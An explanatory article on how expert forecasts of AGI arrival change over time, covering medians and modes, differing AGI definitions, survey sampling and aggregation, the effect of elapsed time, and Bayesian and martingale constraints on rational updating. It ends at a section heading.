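# How experts change their AI timelines: gradual updating, sudden conversion and how to tell them apart

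## What does it mean for an AI timeline to change?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability, such as doing most skilled mental work as well as people do. AI researchers, company heads, professional forecasters and members of forecasting websites publish these forecasts, and other people use them to plan. A government, charity or doctoral student expecting such AI in three years has reason to choose differently from one expecting it in thirty.

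In 2020, the median forecast for artificial general intelligence on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was about 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Some forecasters shortened their timelines gradually, while others kept a distant date for years and then abandoned it within months. Observers disagree about whether these sudden changes were responses to news or to trends that anyone could have seen earlier. The disagreement is hard to settle without knowing what changed in each case. A published date can move because the forecaster's belief changed, because they summarised the same belief differently or switched to another milestone, or because a year passed.

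### One belief, several dates

Strictly, a timeline is a person's or group's probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability, usually with some probability left for the possibility that it never does. Few people publish the whole distribution. Most give a single number from it, commonly the median, which is the date by which they think AI has a 50% chance of reaching that level. Others give the mode, the single most likely year. A forecaster can also fix the year and report the probability, as in "30% by 2040".

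*What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum note, points out that the average date is infinite or undefined for anyone who gives some probability to the milestone never arriving, so the average is of little use here. The note takes most people to mean the median. One reader replied that they usually think in modes, and that modes tend to fall earlier.

Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, sets out a 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of April 2025. The forecast is for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's distribution peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of that year because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out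 the earliest and latest tenths, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. So "2028", "2030" and "about one chance in four by the end of 2028" are all fair summaries of the same opinion. Ord complains that a listener who hears "four years" takes it to mean something like three to five.

Journalists have compared different summary statistics of a forecast and reported the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's group complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had compared its old modal year (the peak of the curve) with a new median (the midpoint). Kokotajlo's median did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers' comparison overstated the shift.

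A median can also carry a condition. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports on a standing panel surveyed in April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Supposing that they do, the median expert put the date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A headline of "AGI by 2050" drops the supposition. If one person held all these numbers, the chance of arrival by 2050 would be 80% of 50%, or 40%, and the unconditional median would fall somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (Panel medians do not combine exactly as one person's numbers do, so this is a rough guide.)

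### Arrival of what?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, roughly means AI that matches or beats skilled humans at most cognitive work, but almost every forecaster defines it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and they test for it with the kinds of cognitive battery that psychologists use on people. The forum essay *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sets the bar at AI that could take over more than 95% of the economy's work from people at a worthwhile cost, counting any new jobs that appear in the future. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel about a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human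 labour. The Metaculus question includes robotics, which the other definitions mostly leave out.

Some of these standards are harder to meet than others, so the same machine can meet one and fail another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) applies the well-educated-adult standard to systems evaluated in 2025 and concludes that they fail it, because they combine strong knowledge with serious deficits in areas such as long-term memory storage. Ord mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that frontier AI already counts as AGI. Some researchers would drop the term. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) has a table that lists a defect for each of several popular definitions. One defect is that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and is therefore a poor measure of generality. A vague term is tolerable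 in forecasting while the milestone is far off, but it becomes a practical problem when people can argue over whether the milestone has already been reached.

Surveys of AI researchers mostly use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom coined it for the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016) because they wanted a term that would not associate the questionnaire with any camp. They defined HLMI as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Katja Grace and colleagues used a stricter definition in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, kept that definition for people who had answered before. For new respondents,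 it changed "high-level" to "human-level" and the threshold to more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Comparing HLMI dates across these surveys therefore means comparing answers to three different questions.

The wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. They asked some of them when machines would outperform humans at every task (HLMI) and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, though the dates should be close because an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of about 70 years. The format of the HLMI question also mattered. Respondents who named the year that matched a given probability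 put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference, which came from random assignment to one format or the other, is as large as most real changes of mind.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026*, which charts the forecasts of people who had made at least two, warns that even the same person often means different things by AGI on different occasions. A forecaster who says 2040 with robots in mind and later says 2032 with only office work in mind may not have changed their opinion.

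### Speed and cause

If a forecast changes while the milestone and the summary stay fixed, the remaining questions are how fast the belief changed and what changed it. These are easy to confuse, as when a critic takes an abrupt reversal as proof that the person had not been paying attention.

Gradual updating means making many small revisions to a timeline, each in proportion to the evidence from that period. A sudden conversion is a large revision made in a short time, after which the person reasons from a different model of the subject. Delayed recognition is a revision prompted by evidence or a trend that the person could have used earlier. A change of mind can be sudden, delayed, both or neither, because "sudden" describes its speed and "delayed" describes its cause.

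Slow change in response to new information is the least controversial case. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. According to the post, he made the change because METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had revised its record of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, newly tested models had continued the fast trend in that record, and he had cut his estimate of the trend's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also lowered the level that he thought an Automated Coder must reach because one new model impressed him, which is more a judgment than a measurement. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in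 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

A forecaster can change his timeline slowly and still change it too late. Suppose that in 2018 he sees a chart of rapidly growing computing power in AI training and distrusts it. He then gives in a little at a time, moving his forecast date two years earlier every January. The chart holds up but contains nothing he could not have weighed at the start. Each step looks measured, but his forecasts trail the evidence throughout. This is not gradual updating in the sense above, because his steps are not in proportion to what he learned each year.

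Fast change can be fully rational. Suppose that a forecaster gives 20% to the hypothesis that AI is already speeding up AI research a great deal, and 80% to the hypothesis that it is not. Outside investigators then publish a finding that had a 40% chance of turning up under the first hypothesis and a 4% chance under the second. The ratio of those chances, here 10, is the Bayes factor: how many times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. It multiplies the odds. Odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and the forecaster's 20% becomes about 71% in a single day. The jump would pass any test of rational updating. It is not even a conversion, because she reasons with the same two hypotheses after the finding as before it. (The numbers are invented.)

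A forecast can change suddenly because the forecaster is catching up on old evidence. Someone who last looked closely at AI in 2019 might spend an afternoon in 2026 with a current coding agent and shorten his forecast by twenty years, even though almost everything he learned that afternoon had been public for years.

Those last two cases are harder to tell apart in real life, as an example from November 2026 shows. METR had estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with most of the speed-up probably due to AI. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland's median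 had been about 2030. The group said METR's report was the largest single influence on the change. It added that, under the most aggressive of the group's own model forecasts from less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration by November was less than 4%.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same episode as delayed recognition. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration in public, so a forecaster who needed METR to confirm it had made a mistake earlier. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he added that many of the updates should have come months before.

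The people in this exchange disagree about the cause, not the speed. The 4% figure doesn't settle that disagreement because it shows only that the result surprised people who used the model. Whether they should have been surprised depends on what was public before November and how credible it was.

### How a date can jump when belief hardly moves

Even the speed of a change is hard to judge from median dates alone, because many people do not expect a single smooth path to AGI. In the forum discussion *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise*, one contributor calls his own timeline bumpy. He thinks either ordinary progress in deep learning will suffice, which puts a bump of probability in the next two decades, or there is a large obstacle that only a major scientific breakthrough will remove. *What Indicators Should We Watch* describes a slow and a fast scenario in detail.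 In the slow one, AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. The fast one could bring AGI within a few years, though the author finds it hard to imagine before the end of 2028. The essay lists observations that would favour one scenario or the other, such as whether training methods that work for mathematics and programming also work for tasks without clear right answers. Such evidence changes how probable each scenario seems, but may not change the dates within it.

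A small model shows what follows for the median. All the figures in it are illustrative arithmetic and nobody's forecast. In the fast scenario the milestone arrives between 2027 and 2037, with every moment in that window equally likely. In the slow scenario it arrives between 2050 and 2110, again with equal chances throughout. Let *w* be the weight that the forecaster puts on the fast scenario. If *w* is below one half, the fast scenario cannot supply a 50% chance by itself, so the median falls in the slow window, at

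2050 + 60 × (0.5 − *w*) / (1 − *w*).

If *w* is above one half, the median falls in the fast window, at

2027 + 10 × 0.5 / *w*.

Raising *w* from 45% to 55% moves the median from about 2055 to about 2036. The odds go from 45:55 to 55:45, which takes a Bayes factor of about 1.5, meaning evidence about 1.5 times as likely under the fast scenario as under the slow one. Of the 19 years the median moves, 13 are the gap between 2037 and 2050, to which the model assigns no probability. The probability of arrival by 2040 rises from 45% to 55%. The mean date, which exists here because the model has no "never", moves by about five years, from 2058 to 2054 in round figures.

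Suppose evidence of the same modest strength arrives every year. The forecaster starts with 10% on the fast scenario and multiplies the odds by 1.5 at each revision. To keep the sums simple, all eight forecasts are made before 2027, so none of the fast window has passed.

| Forecast | Weight on the fast scenario (equal to the chance of arrival by 2040) | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2077 |
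| 2 | 14% | 2075 |
| 3 | 20% | 2073 |
| 4 | 27% | 2069 |
| 5 | 36% | 2063 |
| 6 | 46% | 2055 |
| 7 | 56% | 2036 |
| 8 | 65% | 2035 |

The weight in the middle column never rises by much more than ten points in a year, and the evidence is equally strong every time. But someone who saw only the last column would think the person drifted for years, suddenly converted between the sixth and seventh forecasts, and then stopped learning. The mode would give a different impression again, because the most likely years are in the fast window from the third forecast onward, and at that forecast the median is still 2073.

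How far a real person's median would jump depends on the gap between her scenarios. If the forecaster instead puts a fixed fifth of her belief on arrival between 2037 and 2050, and shifts the rest from 45:55 to 55:45 as before, the median moves only from about 2046 to 2041. In general, the median shifts by roughly the change in cumulative probability at the median divided by the probability per year around it, so a small change of belief can move it many years when the probability per year is low.

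Published curves tend to have one hump and a long tail, as Ord notes of the three forecasters he compares, so a median will rarely jump across a gap with no probability in it. But a median in the thin tail can still move many years after a small change in probability. When Kokotajlo raised his chance of human-level AI by 2040 from 30% in 2018 to 40% in early 2020, his median moved from about 2070 to about 2050, according to a rough reconstruction by the AI Futures Project. His curve is now much steeper near the middle. By Ord's account he puts 35% on the four years of the next US presidential term, or nearly 9% a year, so another ten points would move his median by little more than a year. The same evidence will therefore usually shift the date of someone with long timelines much further than that of someone with short ones, even when both respond to it equally well.

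### What the passing of time does

The model above leaves out the calendar, which moves forecasts too. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the milestone has the same chance of arriving in any year, given that it has not arrived so far. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. With a constant hazard of 3% a year, applied continuously, the probability of arrival within *t* years is 1 − *e*^(−0.03*t*), which reaches one half at about 23 years. (These figures, too, are illustrative arithmetic.)

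In 2026 this forecaster's median is therefore 2049. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, the median is 2054. It stays 23 years ahead even though the forecaster's view has not changed. Over the same five years, the probability of arrival by 2050 falls from about 51% to 43% because fewer years remain. A reporter comparing the two medians could write that the forecaster had pushed AGI back by five years. A less obvious mistake is to read an unchanged date as an unchanged view. A forecaster who says 2049 in both 2026 and 2031 has become more optimistic about the speed of progress, because reaching 50% in the remaining 18 years requires a hazard of about 3.8%.

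Some forecasting methods estimate the chance of AGI given that it does not exist yet. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* describes one by the researcher Tom Davidson. His central estimate, which is explicitly subject to this condition, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. A later estimate by such a method has to account for the additional years without AGI.

Unless the hazard is constant, the fact that nothing has happened yet changes the forecast for the years ahead, as a participant in the bimodal-timelines discussion observes. In the two-scenario model the change is drastic. Suppose a forecaster starts with 55% on the fast scenario and a median of 2036, and the first half of the fast window passes without an arrival. By the beginning of 2032, the lack of an arrival has been twice as likely under the slow scenario as under the fast one, so the weight on the fast scenario drops to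 about 38% and the median moves to about 2062. Correct reasoning requires this full shift of 26 years, even though only five uneventful years have passed.

These effects matter when reading actual revisions. 80,000 Hours notes that the Metaculus median for AGI rose by two years in the year to February 2026. Under a constant hazard, the median would have risen by one year simply because a year had passed, so only about half of the revision may reflect a gloomier view of progress. Forecasts stated as a distance drift the other way, shrinking over time even if the expected date stays the same. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told Axios in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years off, or roughly 2031 to 2035. Later in 2026 he gave two to three years, or 2028 to 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Less than a year had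 passed between the two statements, so the rest of the shortening is a change in his forecast.

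## How are experts' forecasts tracked over time, and what can each method miss?

Two remarks to journalists, like those of Hassabis, are limited evidence of what someone believes. Several groups keep better records. AI Impacts, a research project on the long-run consequences of AI, surveyed authors from leading AI publication venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Almost all the questions in the first three rounds were identical, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The project invited a new list of authors each time, so the series is a repeated cross-section, which puts the same questions to a new sample in each round.

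A panel surveys the same people more than once. Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a small one for *Forecasting AI Progress*, recontacting in 2019 all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger one, LEAP, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Metaculus keeps its questions open for years. The AI Futures Project has compiled dated logs of what Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have said, and publishes a quantitative model that turns assumptions about AI progress into dates.

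| Record | Who answers | How often | Question | Can it separate a change of mind from a change of sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Authors at leading AI venues, newly invited each time | 2016, 2022, 2023, 2024 | Date of HLMI or of full automation | No |
| 2016–2019 recontact study | 49 researchers | Twice | Date of HLMI, in the same words both times | Yes, but with very few people |
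| LEAP | 339 experts, 60 proven forecasters, about 1,400 members of the public | Monthly, mostly with new questions | AI progress, adoption and effects | Yes, where a question is repeated |
| Metaculus | Anyone with an account | Continuously | Date at which an AI system meets written criteria | Not from the headline median |
| Dated log | One person | Whenever the person says something | Varies with the occasion | There is no sample, but the milestone may change |
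| Published model | The model's builders | With each version | Dates implied by stated assumptions | There is no sample, but the code may change |

### Different people, different dates

Survey forecasts depend heavily on who is asked. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, put the same questions to people at three conferences in the summer of 2018. Two were large general meetings in Stockholm, and the third, in Prague, was devoted to human-level AI. The Prague attendees gave earlier dates and were less uncertain about them, and the choice of conference had a statistically significant effect on every forecast. The paper also describes a survey by Toby Walsh in which two groups of experts gave median HLMI dates of 2065 and 2061, while readers of a news article about a poker-playing program gave 2039. If the mix of such groups changed between survey rounds,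 the results would shift by years even if nobody had changed their mind.

AI Impacts reported that its 2023 survey expanded from two venues to six and from about 700 participants to 2,778. Comparing only authors from the original two venues would account for this change in the mix of respondents.

A fixed list of venues does not entirely solve the problem, because the people who publish there change. The fourth round went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. It thinks the survey probably under-represents staff of the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at these venues. The researchers closest to the newest systems may therefore be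 dropping out of the sample. It is unclear how much this matters. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, but only 8% of their respondents worked at top AI laboratories, compared with 18% of the people they had set out to represent.

A review of forecasting methods, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), warns that surveys may also over-represent researchers who are optimistic about their field. A constant bias harms tracking less than a changing one. If every survey round over-represents optimists equally, each date is too early, but the change between rounds may still be about right.

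A panel follows the same people over time, but it can only track those who keep responding. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, researchers recontacted 352 people, of whom 84 replied, and they could match 49 of those to their earlier answers. In 2016 those 49 had put the 50% date for HLMI at 2062, against 2058 for the whole sample, so they already differed slightly from the people who dropped out. Non-respondents were about twice as likely as respondents to have taken their first degree in Asia (29% against 14%). In the study's new 2019 sample, people with Asian first degrees gave timelines 49% shorter than people with North American ones. When the researchers considered all the demographic variables together, none significantly predicted who replied, so the imbalance may be chance, though it is hard to tell with only 49 people.

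LEAP is large enough to do better, and it pays its experts $2,000 for a full year of surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy. Expert completions still fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of the group the organisers meant to represent. Murphy and colleagues gave these respondents less weight to restore the proportion and found that their main results hardly changed. Panelists can also compare their forecasts with those of the others, so some may change their minds because they are on the panel, an effect that weighting cannot remove.

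In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the first wave for the first time. It asked how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 of a level in nine months, but among participants matched across the two waves, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Surveying two separate samples instead of the same panel would have shown the small rise but hidden most of these individual changes. Because the repeated question was about impact, the wave didn't measure how the panel's AGI dates had changed.

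On Metaculus, people join, leave and revise their forecasts as they please, and the headline median gives more weight to recent forecasts. The median can therefore move toward shorter timelines because newcomers with short timelines join or because regular forecasters change their minds. Telling these apart requires the forecast histories of individual users.

### When an unchanged date hides a changed question

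The 2019 study also shows how a new definition can hide a change in opinion as well as create the appearance of one. Among new respondents, the 50% date was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 sample's 2058, and Zhang's team concluded that expert opinion was stable. Among the 49 returning respondents, the date moved from 2062 to 2076, a large shift but not a statistically significant one.

The new respondents, however, were forecasting an easier milestone, because their definition of HLMI covered only 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 definition covered every task. The easier milestone should come first, so if researchers in 2019 expected it no earlier than the 2016 respondents had expected the harder one, their timelines may well have lengthened. That would fit the panel's results, but the panel is too small to confirm it.

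### Turning many answers into one date

Organisers combine hundreds of forecasts, and their choice of method can change the result. In the surveys that ask about HLMI, each respondent supplies three points, such as a 10% chance within 15 years, 50% within 40 and 90% within 100. Analysts fit a smooth curve to these points, usually a gamma distribution, to estimate that person's probability of HLMI by any given year. The 2016 researchers averaged everyone's probabilities for each year and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Zhang's team instead used the two numbers that define a gamma curve, its shape and its scale. They took the median of each across respondents and found the year in which the resulting curve reached 50%. They preferred this method partly because extreme answers affect it less.

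The first method put the 50% chance of HLMI in the 2016 answers at 45 years, or 2061. The second method gives 2058 for the same answers. Comparing the published 2061 with the 2019 study's 2060 suggests that timelines shortened by a year, but using the second method throughout shows them lengthening by two. The choice of method therefore changes the direction of the shift, although both differences are too small to mean much.

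The effect is larger for remote milestones because a few people give very distant dates. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single broadly capable system would be able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do. For a 50% chance, the median answer was 50 years, the mean was 106 years, and the combined curve gave about 56 years. Fifteen of the 164 respondents gave at least one answer of more than 5,000 years, which the researchers took to mean "never". A gamma curve always rises toward 100%, so it can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive. Zhang's team acknowledged this weakness in their own curves, especially for the far future.

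### Asking for years or asking for probabilities

In both Zhang's survey and the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, some respondents named years for given probabilities (the fixed-probabilities form) and others gave probabilities for given years (the fixed-years form). In an analysis of Zhang's new sample that controlled for demographics, the fixed-probabilities form produced timelines 57% shorter. If a person given the fixed-years form put the 50% point 40 years away, this estimate implies that a similar person given the other form would put it about 17 years away. The fixed-probabilities form also produced shorter timelines in the 2016 survey.

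When every round of a survey randomly assigns the two question forms in the same proportions, the difference between the forms does not distort comparisons across rounds. It can still distort a comparison between a survey that used one form and a survey that used the other. Similarly, an expert who says "I expect it by 2050" at one time and "30% by 2040" at another may not have changed their view, because giving a year and giving a probability are answers to different questions.

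The gap between forecasts about tasks and forecasts about jobs varies between surveys, so the measured change in timelines depends on which question is used. The gap was 75 years in 2016, according to figures cited by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and 56 years in the fourth round, as Portfolio reports. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the expected time to human-level performance fell by one to five decades, depending on the question, as AI Impacts noted. Smaller changes to the questions can also complicate tracking. AI Impacts made a few between 2016 and 2022, according to its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

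### LEAP's vote share that became a probability

LEAP's first report misdescribed one of its questions. Murphy and colleagues originally wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. The experts had actually estimated the percentage of LEAP panelists who would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid" over "moderate" and "slow" as the best description. Yarrow Bouchard, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal worked out its consequences.

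A predicted share of votes is a different quantity from a probability. Suppose an expert gives probability *p* to rapid progress, expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects a share *b* to choose it even if it does not. The share that the expert should expect is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

An expert's answer alone doesn't reveal how likely they think rapid progress is, because experts with very different beliefs can give the same answer. In an invented example, three experts all answer 23%. The first gives rapid progress a 5% chance but thinks the panel is easily impressed. This expert expects 80% of the panel to report rapid progress if it happens, and 20% to report it if it doesn't. The second gives it a 23% chance and trusts the panel to judge correctly every time. The third gives it a 40% chance but expects only half the panel to recognise it if it happens,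 and 5% to report it if it doesn't.

After the criticism, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to state that the average expert predicts 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, defended the question's design, arguing that in 2030 the organisers will be able to count the votes and score the forecasts, even though people may still be arguing about how fast progress was. He also thought the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal agreed that it did not invalidate the other results.

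Correcting the description could not fix the answers. At least one forecaster on the panel said he had misread the question, and others probably did too. If the institute repeats the question with clearer instructions, some answers may change only because panelists now understand it.

LEAP's later AGI question avoids the confusion between shares and probabilities, because experts give a probability and a year. But they are still forecasting the panel's opinion, since the event is that most panelists agree AGI exists. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take another five years to agree that it exists should answer 2045.

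### Logs, models and the newspapers of January 2026

A log of one person's statements avoids sampling problems, but the person seldom answers the same question each time. The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's AGI medians includes his November 2020 forecast for a "point of no return" and his November 2023 forecast for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Where Kokotajlo named only a year, Lifland, who compiled the record, plotted the middle of that year, so an apparent change of a few months may be an artefact of the graph. Lifland's own entry for 2020 is a Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI", an easier milestone than AGI. He is not sure when he expected AGI at the time, but thinks his date was probably later.

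Logs are also better at recording when a forecast changed than why. Lifland moved his median earlier twice between July 2022 and mid-2024, and for both changes he writes that he has forgotten the reason, or exactly what it was. His guesses, which include spending time with people who had shorter timelines, are the only indication readers have of whether new evidence moved him.

A published model makes the reasons for a changed forecast easier to see, because anyone can check which assumption changed. Its output can still change for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the correction of an error. Lifland gave corrections to the group's model as one reason for lengthening his own forecast in July 2025. The builders' own forecasts can also differ from the model's output. In January 2026, Lifland expected the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than his model predicted, and AI that matches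 top human experts about a year and a half earlier than it predicted.

The model can also produce two different central dates from the same assumptions, depending on whether it is run once with every input at its median or thousands of times with randomly drawn inputs, taking the median of the resulting dates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a milestone needs both enough computing power and a research breakthrough, and that each is equally likely to come at any time between 2026 and 2034, independently of the other. Each has a median of 2030, so a single run with median inputs gives 2030. But the milestone has to wait for whichever comes second. The chance that both have arrived by year *t* is ((*t* − 2026)/8)², which reaches one half in the second half of 2031, so the median from random draws falls then.

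In January 2026, after the AI Futures Project released a new model, newspapers overstated Kokotajlo's shift by mixing up most of these quantities. The Guardian reported in its headline that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. According to the project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all compared the group's old most likely year with the new model's output at median inputs, and the Washington Post also compared that old year with Kokotajlo's new median. All four papers also implied that the default date on the model's website was Kokotajlo's, when it came from Lifland's inputs. Lifland has longer timelines than Kokotajlo, so this made Kokotajlo's shift look larger.

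The group accepted part of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

### What happened between two surveys

Even a survey without these faults would not show how quickly views changed if the organisers ran it only once a year, because it would give the group's view on two dates and nothing in between. AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey after what it called "an eventful fourteen months", during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The aggregate HLMI date came 13 years closer over the same period. Researchers may have revised their forecasts a little every month, or in a single week after using ChatGPT. They may also have shortened their timelines by much more than 13 years in the spring and then partly changed back, in which case the two surveys would miss most of the movement.

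More frequent surveys would help to date a shift in the group, but they could still mislead about how its members changed their minds. Suppose 100 forecasters each shorten their timelines by 20 years over a year. They might all update gradually, by about five months every week, or each might make the whole change in a single week, with those weeks spread evenly over the year. The average date would fall along the same smooth line in both cases. A weekly survey with a new sample each time would probably not reveal the difference either, because experts' dates vary so widely to begin with.

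Distinguishing gradual updating from sudden conversion requires asking the same people the same question repeatedly, at short intervals. LEAP's monthly waves could narrow the timing of a person's change to about a month if the organisers included the AGI question in every wave, but by the eighth wave they had asked it only once.

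## How should a forecast move if the forecaster is reasoning well?

If an expert answered the same question every month for years, her answers would show how fast her forecast had moved, but not whether it had moved as it should. We could compare each revision with the evidence behind it, but we would have to agree on what the evidence meant. Probability theory provides a check that doesn't require this agreement, because a rational forecaster's probabilities must satisfy certain constraints over time, whatever the evidence turns out to be.

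### Today's forecast is an average of tomorrow's

The basic constraint is the martingale property: a rational forecaster's expected future probability equals her present one. Let *A* be the event that AGI arrives by 2040. Next year the forecaster will see one of several possible pieces of evidence, *e*, and will then hold the probability P(*A* given *e*). Weighting each of these future probabilities by the chance that she now gives to seeing that evidence, and adding them up, gives

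Σ P(*e*) × P(*A* given *e*) = Σ P(*A* and *e*) = P(*A*).

The first step is the definition of conditional probability, and the second adds up the probabilities of all the ways *A* can happen, which gives her probability today. If she says 30% now but expects her forecast next year to average 40%, she already has reasons for the higher number and is not using them.

A forecaster who reasons well can sometimes predict the direction of her next update, though people often take this principle to mean that she can't. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an election in an essay on why people's worry about AI keeps rising. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won is about to open the newspaper that will settle it. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise to 100%. She can't adopt the higher figure in advance because there is a 1% chance that her confidence will drop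 to zero. Her expected change is zero, since a 99% chance of gaining one point balances a 1% chance of losing 99.

Carlsmith thinks that people should usually expect evidence to move them toward what they already believe. Someone who puts 80% on AGI by 2050 would expect that figure to rise gradually, and someone who puts 10% on it would expect to grow more sceptical. He gives an exception, which he credits to Katja Grace. A traveller on a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that a waterfall there would be big enough to kill her, so her probability of death is 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. She should be 80% confident that she will see no sign and raise her probability of death to 10%, even though she thinks she will probably live.

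Some sceptical views of AGI have this structure. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI by 2040 requires continued growth in computing power, which she considers 80% likely, and then a breakthrough with a 25% chance. Her forecast is 20%. As the growth continues she should drift up to 25%, and she can say so in advance. But if she finds herself at 60%, continued growth cannot be the reason, because she had already allowed for it. Either she has learned something about the breakthrough, or the earlier number did not reflect what she believed. (Carlsmith suspects the latter in his own case, and blames a gap between gut feeling and explicit belief.)

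### How large a rise should anyone expect?

The martingale property also limits how likely a large increase can be. Let *p* be the present probability and *h* the chance that it will ever reach *x* times its present value. Suppose the forecaster stops updating as soon as it does. Her final probability is then at least *xp* in those cases and at least zero in all others, so it averages at least *h* × *xp*. This average must equal *p*, so *h* is at most 1/*x*.

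As Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that a probability of theirs will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will grow tenfold. A forecaster at 10% on AGI by 2040 should think it at most one-sixth likely that she will ever reach 60%. The bound also applies to falls, because when the probability of an event falls, the probability that it won't happen rises. Someone at 90% puts 10% on the event not happening. If she came down to 50%, that 10% would have grown fivefold, so she should think this at most 20% likely.

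Carlsmith applies this reasoning to a sceptic who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 0.1% and is waiting for conventional academic support, such as a paper in *Nature*. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper appearing, and would raise the estimate above 1% after reading it, the estimate should already be above 0.1%. The same check works for timelines. Suppose an expert gives AGI by 2040 a 10% chance, but would raise that to 50% if she saw an AI system carry out months of independent research. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of seeing that within five years, her present forecast should be at least 20%. Asking people what would change their minds, and how likely they think it is, can therefore expose an inconsistency before any evidence arrives.

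The bound is much less useful for judging a person who has already changed their forecast. A forecaster who reasons well can have a one-in-six chance of going from 10% to 60%, so that rise is only weak evidence of bad reasoning. A rise from 1% to 60% is harder to excuse. If a hundred experts at 10% all rise to 60%, those are not a hundred separate one-in-six surprises, because the experts were all reading the same news. The bound also gives no reason to keep an old estimate. Carlsmith's advice is to say "oops" if you said 0.1% last year and believe 10% now.

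### A test that compares movement with learning

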